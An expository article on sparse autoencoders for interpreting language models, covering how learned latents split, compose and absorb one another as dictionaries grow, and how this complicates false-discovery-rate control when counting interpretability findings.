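# Choosing the unit of discovery when learned features split and absorb each other

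## Sparse autoencoders and what a claim of discovery says

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. They train SAEs mostly on language models, then search the list for directions that track something recognisable, such as French text or praise in a film review. The literature is already large. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies.

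A claim that an SAE entry tracks some property is a discovery picked from thousands of candidates. Statisticians have good methods for keeping false discoveries rare in that situation, but all of them depend on counting discoveries and how many are false. With an SAE it is unclear what to count, because training with different settings produces different entries.

### Concepts as directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used as a test bed, this vector has 768 coordinates. Researchers first hoped to interpret individual neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

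The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where vⱼ is the direction for concept j and aⱼ measures how strongly that concept is present. This is a simplification. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite work in which days, months and years lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though the reading of those circles is still in dispute.

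A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more concepts than that must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but cautioned that they did not know how much would carry over to real networks.

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two concepts, a₁ and a₂, are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a single number, x = a₁ − a₂, stores both. A positive x is read as the first concept and a negative x as the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000, and this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. The best linear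 readout recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are. So a network can pack many concepts into few dimensions if few of them are active at once, but recovering them takes a nonlinear step and more candidate directions than dimensions.

### The autoencoder

An SAE supplies both. In the standard form, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

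f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. Each entry of f, together with its column of D, is a latent. For latent i, fᵢ is its activation on the input and column i of D is its decoder direction. The latent is active, or "fires", when fᵢ is above zero. The width of the dictionary is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on an input.

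Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes having many or large activations, and λ weights this penalty against the error. In the original design, S(f) is the sum of the activations, and penalizing it has the side effect of shrinking them. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for every latent.

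Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. L0 stays between 35 and 44 throughout, so the widest SAE describes each activation with fewer than one in two thousand of its latents. Reconstruction error falls with every increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, with no natural stopping point in the series.

### Latents and features

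The loss is low when a few latents rebuild the activation well, but it doesn't measure whether those latents correspond to anything the model represents. A latent, which is a component of the SAE, is therefore different from a feature, which is a property that the model itself represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, so readers can easily confuse a count of latents with a count of features.

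Researchers set an SAE's width, or number of latents, before training, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Shi and colleagues point out that a collection of 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. One SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million ever fired. Even the latents that do fire may not match features one to one. A broad latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and a general latent may not fire on cases that a more specific latent has absorbed.

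### Three claims about a latent

Papers that report an interesting latent usually make one of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The weakest is that the latent goes with a label: its activation is higher on positive reviews, say, than on negative ones. Researchers test this with correlations, or with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A k-sparse probe is the same thing restricted to k latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model that classifies tokens starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases that the latent catches; 1 is perfect.)

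A researcher may also claim that the latent matches a description in words. Latents usually get their names this way, often from a glance at the texts on which they fire most strongly. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider such a glance weak evidence. They ask that the description predict whether the latent fires on texts that weren't used to write it, including near misses on which it shouldn't fire. Even a good score needs a comparison, because according to Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

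The claim of most practical interest is that changing the latent changes the model's output. In an ablation, the researcher sets the latent's activation to zero and runs the rest of the model. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation x. A careful edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the researcher instead replaces x with the edited reconstruction, the measured effect also includes the effect of losing whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

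Finding a latent by the first kind of evidence does not settle the third. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested how well a latent's association with the output predicts the effect of ablating it. In one example, Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranks first by association barely changes this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after the fact, so it is only an illustration, but the aggregate results are stronger evidence. Across four pairs of model and SAE, a linear fit of output on latent activation predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 17–35% of the cases where there was one. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes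 in the activation, were right in 91–97% of those cases.

Testing a network on ordinary text shows how its output varies across the combinations of activations that such text produces. An edit can create a combination that ordinary text doesn't produce, so two networks could agree on every natural prompt and still respond differently to the same edit.

### Null hypotheses and error rates

For the label claim, at least, researchers have a standard way to test whether chance could explain the result. The null hypothesis is that there is nothing to find, for instance that a latent's activation is unrelated to whether a review is positive. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

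A single test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the null is true, and an SAE allows many tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, considers a researcher searching a dictionary of 32,000 latents for sentiment. If no latent were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the effect with a randomly initialised language model. Although the model has learned nothing, several directions in its activations correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which uncorrected tests on a brain scan of a dead salmon picked out regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. In both cases, correcting for the number of tests should remove the result.

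Two error rates are in common use. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding. The simplest way to hold it at 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold for each test at 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With 32,000 latents that threshold is about 0.0000016, so the tests will miss many real but modest effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient target, the false discovery rate (FDR), for work in which a few errors are tolerable. The FDR is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones; the ratio counts as zero if there are no findings.

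Their procedure takes m p-values and a target rate q. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank i at which the p-value is no greater than q × i/m, and reject the null hypotheses at that rank and all ranks before it. They illustrated it with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attack, using q = 0.05. These are the six smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
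|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |

Bonferroni gives three findings and Benjamini-Hochberg gives four, since every p-value from the fifth onward is above its threshold. The fourth was the difference in mortality, the result the trial's authors had stressed.

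The original proof of the guarantee covers independent tests, and later work extended it to some forms of dependence. The guarantee applies to the average over repetitions of the study. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, warn that when tests are correlated, the share of false findings can vary widely from one list to another. Often there are no findings at all, and then a list has far more errors than the nominal rate suggests.

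### Alone, or given everything else

"Unrelated to the outcome" can mean two things. Under the marginal null, the latent on its own does not help predict the outcome. Under the conditional null, it adds no information about the outcome once all the other latents are known.

The marginal null can be true when the conditional null is false, and vice versa. Candès and colleagues give an example equivalent to two fair coins and an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so the marginal null is true for each coin and the conditional null is false for both. The reverse is probably more common with latents. Suppose one latent fires on words of praise and another on exclamation marks, which enthusiastic reviewers also use. The exclamation latent will correlate with positive reviews, so its marginal null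 is false. But it may add no information once the praise latent is known, in which case its conditional null is true.

Testing the conditional null is therefore the stricter and better way to separate a signal from latents that merely correlate with it. But whether the null is true depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. Adding an exact copy of the praise latent makes the null true of both copies, because each is redundant given the other, even though the model, the reviews and the strength of the relation between praise and sentiment have not changed. Candès and colleagues note a similar case with three variables, any two of which determine the third. The outcome plainly depends on them, yet the conditional null is true of all three.

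### What the error rate counts

Splitting also affects the error rate when the null is marginal. Suppose a study reports ten latents and one is a false alarm, so 10% of its findings are false. If the nine good latents are all fragments of a single concept, then counting concepts instead of latents gives two findings, and 50% are false. The data and the p-values are the same under both counts. Only the unit of discovery differs, meaning the object that a finding is about and that counts as one in the error rate.

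Geneticists face a version of this problem. A variant with no effect of its own may correlate with a nearby variant that has one, and geneticists often accept the first as a sign of which region matters. Candès and colleagues object that the claim is then about regions while the error rate is still calculated over variants, and that the result can be completely misleading.

A gene or a voxel (a cube of brain tissue in a scan) is defined before anyone runs the analysis, so two laboratories can test the same one. But a latent exists only because someone trained an SAE with a certain width, sparsity penalty, layer and random seed, and a second laboratory using other settings may have no such latent to test.

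Benjamini and Hochberg wrote that their m hypotheses are "assumed to be known in advance". A researcher can meet that condition by freezing the dictionary before looking at any labels. The error rate will then be valid for the latents in that dictionary, but it won't show whether those latents were the right things to count. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and concluded that the choice of size is subjective and that researchers should try several to see which suits the task. Choosing a size this way also determines how many discoveries are possible.

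## Splitting and composition as dictionaries grow

A latent from a narrow dictionary may have a near copy in a wider one, be replaced by several more specific latents, or have no counterpart. Researchers disagree about which outcome is typical, and so about whether a finding about one latent would hold at a different width.

### The first reports of splitting

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together seemed to fire wherever the single latent had. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong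 response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

These splits reflected differences in what the model predicts. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary had a narrower version, specific to machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Some latents split from one width to the next but others merged, so the refinement did not form a tree.

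Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent. If so, dictionary size determines only the level of detail, and finding the correct number of latents is less important than it seems.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

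Leask and colleagues tested that idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They devised one experiment to test completeness and another to test atomicity.

SAE stitching tests whether an SAE's dictionary is complete. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents something twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the small SAE.

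Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent in the large SAE counts as novel if its highest similarity to any latent in the small SAE is below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They chose both values based on how well similarity predicted the change in error, so neither is a general standard for deciding whether two latents are the same. They then linked each reconstruction latent to all the small-SAE latents above the threshold and swapped each linked cluster as a block.

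Adding novel latents and swapping clusters of latents turned the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary, step by step, into the 12,288-latent one. The additions raised the average number of active latents (L0), while the swaps usually lowered it because the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents.

The novel latents are evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where that latent fires, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises, but by half as much. A researcher who found no "make sure" latent in the smaller dictionary would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't represent the phrase.

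Of the 1,536 latents in the large dictionary, 657 have no close counterpart among the 768 in the small one. The other 879 do, but they outnumber the small dictionary's latents, so some must share a counterpart. Doubling the width once therefore both adds new latents and splits existing ones.

### Why sparsity favours combinations

Some reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. This suggests composition, in which one latent represents a combination of features, since splitting alone doesn't explain the pattern.

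Leask and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and describe the blue square with one. The nine latents contain no new information, but they make the description sparser.

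Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions b and s of length 1, and a blue square produces the activation b + s. Two separate latents, each with activation 1, reconstruct it exactly, and their activations sum to 2. A single "blue square" latent with direction (b + s)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. If the training penalty is the sum of activations, the combined latent reduces it by 29%. The loss does not penalize the three extra dictionary entries.

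A study of how the model represents "blue" would get a different result at each width. The small dictionary has one latent that fires on everything blue, while the large one has three, each for a different shape. If the shapes are equally common, each of the three misses two thirds of the blue objects.

The same arithmetic applies when one feature occurs only together with another, as base64-encoded text occurs only in base64. Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, with this penalty, no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active. A general base64 latent plus an "encodes text" latent would break that rule, because the second would activate only alongside the first. The penalty is lower if encoded text gets its own latent that includes the general base64 direction. The general latent then stays inactive on those strings, which is absorption,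 and if every kind of base64 string gets its own latent, the general one is no longer needed. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general base64 feature, since the training objective would favor splitting even if the model had one.

Dorrell's theory also bears on the conjecture about unlimited dictionaries. In the limit of very wide dictionaries, the optimal solution assigns a latent to every ray in the data (each distinct direction in which an activation points). Such a dictionary would be closer to an index of the training data than to a list of true features. His proof doesn't describe current dictionaries, because it needs the number of latents to grow with the square of the number of training examples, which is far more than any real SAE has.

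### Latents made of other latents

To test whether real latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE learns to reconstruct each direction from a few "meta-latents". For the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction.

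A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions are informative in general, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

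The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So large-dictionary latents seem to contain directions that a smaller dictionary has as separate entries. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could be information specific to Einstein, in which case "scientist plus German plus famous" is an incomplete description of the latent.

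Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. Their evidence comes from two small language models, and they did not study SAEs with millions of latents.

### The recovery principle

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view. They take the linear representation hypothesis literally and assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. They call the listed directions atoms and ask what an SAE too small to hold them all would learn.

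They first proved that the list is unique if every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. Under this condition, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active entries on some input.

The theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because they fail its richness condition. No object has two colours, and every blue square has blue and square in equal strength, so nine latents can describe every object with one active entry even though each object really has two features. If some objects were faintly blue but very square, their activations would not lie along b + s, and a single "blue square" latent would leave an error. Composition is most attractive when features occur together in fixed proportions, and whether a model's features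 do so is an empirical question.

The main theorem, the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with m latents, where m is smaller than M. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active, and rank the atoms from most to least prevalent. The tail mass T(m) is the total prevalence of all atoms after the m-th. A dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i if

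pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. Roughly, a dictionary could hold the m most common atoms and miss only the tail, so the best possible error is at most on the order of T(m). Getting an atom wrong costs an amount that grows with its prevalence. A dictionary that mishandled an atom much more common than the whole tail would therefore have too large an error to be near the optimum. As m grows the tail shrinks, and the list of recovered atoms gets longer without losing its earlier members.

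The theorem also requires that the strengths vary, that each atom in any pair sometimes occurs without the other, and that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents, K. A second version allows families in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child.

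The guarantee is weak in numbers. If prevalence falls with the square of rank, it covers on the order of √m atoms. Even with C set at a generous 1, that is 64 of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share, so the theorem probably understates what SAEs do. It motivates the following predictions without setting their size:

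- Many latents in a small dictionary have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share many latents.
- Sufficiently large dictionaries contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears at a middle width should come back.

### What persists from one width to the next

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which can be compared with others, for example by a search engine. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents, k, rose with width from 32 to 128.

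For the first prediction they matched latents one to one, accepting pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A direction counts as persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persisted through all five larger dictionaries. They repeated the test at three widths after retraining the smaller dictionary with k = 128:

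| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The headline persistence rate of about 70% is the highest of the three widths. At width 32,768, fewer than half of the directions persist, even though they only have to match two larger dictionaries. Common latents are more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Claims about rare latents in large dictionaries are therefore the least likely to hold when the width changes.

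The second prediction was tested with dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 0%. Some of the collections overlap, which should raise the highest match rates, but principal component analysis had the same advantage.

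For the third, they looked for latents that match known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, the best latent at every level of each hierarchy was most accurate at width 65,536 or 131,072. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 pairs in which one latent usually fires whenever a narrower one does, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

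The clearest case of a returning parent is the latent for words that start with "a". This is the share of words with four two-letter beginnings on which it fires:

| Width and k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, k = 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072, k = 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have taken over most of those words. At the largest width, these narrow latents remain, and the general latent again covers its earlier range of words.

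Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with one latent learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn the three atoms separately. But describing a cat then takes two active latents instead of one, so learning "pet" as its own latent requires a larger k as well as a wider dictionary.

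The prefix experiment changed both the dictionary width and k, the number of latents allowed to be active. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries k = 128 as well, the loss at middle widths disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. A larger k may therefore bring back a lost parent without increasing the width.

However, setting k to 128 lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons in the first table. The larger dictionaries in those comparisons kept their original settings, so a mismatch in k may account for part of the drop. Still, a researcher who tunes k to keep general latents intact could end up with fewer latents that match across widths.

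### How far the two findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Peng and colleagues ask how many of a small dictionary's latents survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues ask what a smaller dictionary lacks compared with a large one. At width 4,096, Gemini has 2,974 persistent directions, equal to about 2% of the size of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. The two results can both hold, because a stable core of that size is compatible with a great deal of novelty, splitting and composition among the other latents.

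The matching rule can also match a mixture to one of its components. If "pet" and "cat" are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with "pet", just above the 0.7 threshold. A "pet" direction could therefore count as persistent in a dictionary that has only "pet plus cat". Real mixtures can be less even, such as the "ab" latent at width 2,048, which is roughly 0.85 parts "ab" to 0.36 parts "a" and would not match "a".

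A latent's direction can also persist while the inputs it fires on change. The general "a" latents at widths 512 and 2,048 both point almost entirely along the "a" direction of the largest dictionary, but the one at width 2,048 does not fire on three quarters of the "ab" words. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations guards against this. Under that rule, persistence at width 4,096 is 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so most of the result holds. These figures are more relevant to a claim that a latent goes with a label, because a test of that claim uses the latent's activations and not its direction.

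The choice of L0 is harder to dismiss. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries have nearly the same L0 at every width, and under the atomic theory, molecules should form in that setting. Their training also used a sparsity penalty, which any reduction in activation lowers. In a TopK SAE, merging two latents helps only by freeing a place among the k active ones, which matters little if k is already large enough. This difference would also explain how the largest Gemini dictionary can hold so many parent-child pairs even though Dorrell's theorem rules out strict ones, since the theorem assumes a penalty on the sum of activations.

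More active latents are not always better, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on small networks that had learned three simple parity tasks, which limited the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found levelled off when the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept rising when it was very weak, because the SAE cut single features into spurious pieces. Too much sparsity pressure can merge a parent into its children, and too little can fragment a feature that has no parts. Nobody knows the right K for a real model, so a researcher cannot simply set L0 to the correct value.

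The two teams also studied different kinds of vector. GPT-2's activations serve to predict the next token, while an embedding summarises a finished text. The early splits of "the" reflected differences in which word comes next, and an embedding model has no next word to predict. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as the natural next test. In an Anthropic SAE, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a shared San Francisco atom and predict that a lower sparsity penalty would separate it out. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for a stable core is good for embeddings but only suggestive for language models, on which most SAE research is done.

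### Latents that tile a curve

Describing features as atoms or compositions assumes that they are separate. But some properties, such as temperature or the time of year, vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. An SAE can cover a manifold with many latents that each fire on a small part of it, which looks like splitting.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct it, one for each direction along two axes. But the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and a single circle could take up dozens. The reason is the same as with the blue square. A point halfway between two axes needs two activations that sum to 1.41, while a latent aimed at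 that point needs an activation of only 1.

They then asked how an SAE would divide its latents between manifolds and rarer features. Let feature i occur with frequency pᵢ and receive nᵢ latents, leaving a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training looks for the allocation that minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

with the total number of latents fixed at N. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and a second would do nothing. If all features are like this, the N latents go to the N most common features, much as in the recovery principle.

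When features can be manifolds, the number of features an SAE finds depends on two rates. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, the gain from tiling common manifolds shrinks so slowly that latents keep going to them instead of to rarer features, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled that manifold.

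Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. The slow rates came from hollow spheres, on which a feature always has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension and tiling stopped. They leave open which case is realistic. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, which is some evidence against heavy tiling. Variation in strength is also close to the condition that limits composition in the atomic theory, so measuring how much feature strengths vary inside a model would help with both questions.

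In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) located curved representations, or manifolds, of age, temperature, weekdays and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE could capture such a manifold with a small group of latents that are all active everywhere on it, or tile it with latents that are each active on one part. The SAEs they studied mixed the two, spreading a manifold over redundant latents with overlapping ranges. In artificial data with known manifolds, small groups of latents captured them best at a moderate L0 and less well at higher or lower values. They conclude that researchers should look for groups of latents that belong together, because one latent shows only a fragment of the manifold.

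Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. They took twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary, ran the names of all 366 days of the year through it, and recovered a curved arrangement of dates from those twelve activations alone. They picked the latents by inspection, so this shows that atoms can produce such a curve, not that they usually do. It also doesn't settle whether twelve latents that each pass a test for time of year should count as twelve findings, because the months are separate features, or as one, because they are pieces of a single manifold.

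## How a general latent loses cases to a specific one

When a broad latent splits cleanly, each piece covers a recognizable share of the old cases, so a researcher can usually find them all. Absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent still looks like a detector for its concept, but it stops firing on some inputs, which can't be predicted from the concept. Chanin and colleagues named the effect and studied it with the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check.

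### Absorption in a toy model

They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each input was a sum of up to four features, which were perpendicular directions of length 1. One feature, the parent, occurred in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer features a child of the parent, so that it still occurred in 5% of inputs but only when the parent did.

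The SAE still learned the two unrelated features correctly. The parent latent kept the right decoder direction, but it now fired only when the parent feature was present without the child feature. The child latent fired whenever the child feature was present, and its decoder direction became the sum of both features' directions.

The parent latent therefore fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. All its firings are correct, so its precision is 100%, but its recall, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%. Reading the texts it fires on will not reveal the fault, because the missed cases are not among them.

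### Why training favours it

Absorption gives the same reduction as the "blue square" latent. On an input with both parent and child, it lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of activations (the L1 norm) from 2 to √2, while the reconstruction stays exact. Averaged over all inputs, the pair's L1 norm falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that a gradual path leads from separate latents to full absorption, and that the loss falls along the whole of it. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, so that an input with both has the activation p + c. A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far absorption has gone:

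| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

An input with only the parent gives activations of 1 and 0. An input with both gives 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If a share q₁ of inputs has both features and a share q₂ has only the parent, the average L1 cost is

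q₁(2 − δ) + q₂

which falls steadily as δ grows. With the toy numbers it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The end point is lower than 0.27 because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes its activation smaller. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, treat directions of fixed length. The cost on an input with both features is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2, so the conclusion holds there too.

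The proof assumes a strict hierarchy and features of constant strength. Chanin and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations and found partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and not at all where the parent's strength was 0.75. The child latent can only add parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent makes up the difference when the parent is strong. In another simulation, where 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent fired alongside the child at 0.67 instead of 1.

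Removing the L1 penalty does not help. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Silencing the parent latent therefore frees a place for another latent.

### The word "short"

Latent 6510, mentioned earlier, detects words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It belongs to an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2. It does not fire on "short". The model can spell this word, and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly, so the activations contain the information. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT".

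To find out which latent carried the first letter, the researchers gave Gemma a prompt with a few words and their first letters, followed by the word "short". They ablated one latent at a time at that word and measured the model's score for "S" minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. Ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

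This result could also arise if latent 1085 identifies the word and later layers work out the spelling from that. To test this, the researchers removed the part of the latent's decoder direction that lies along the "starts with S" probe and ablated only what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model was using the letter direction within the latent.

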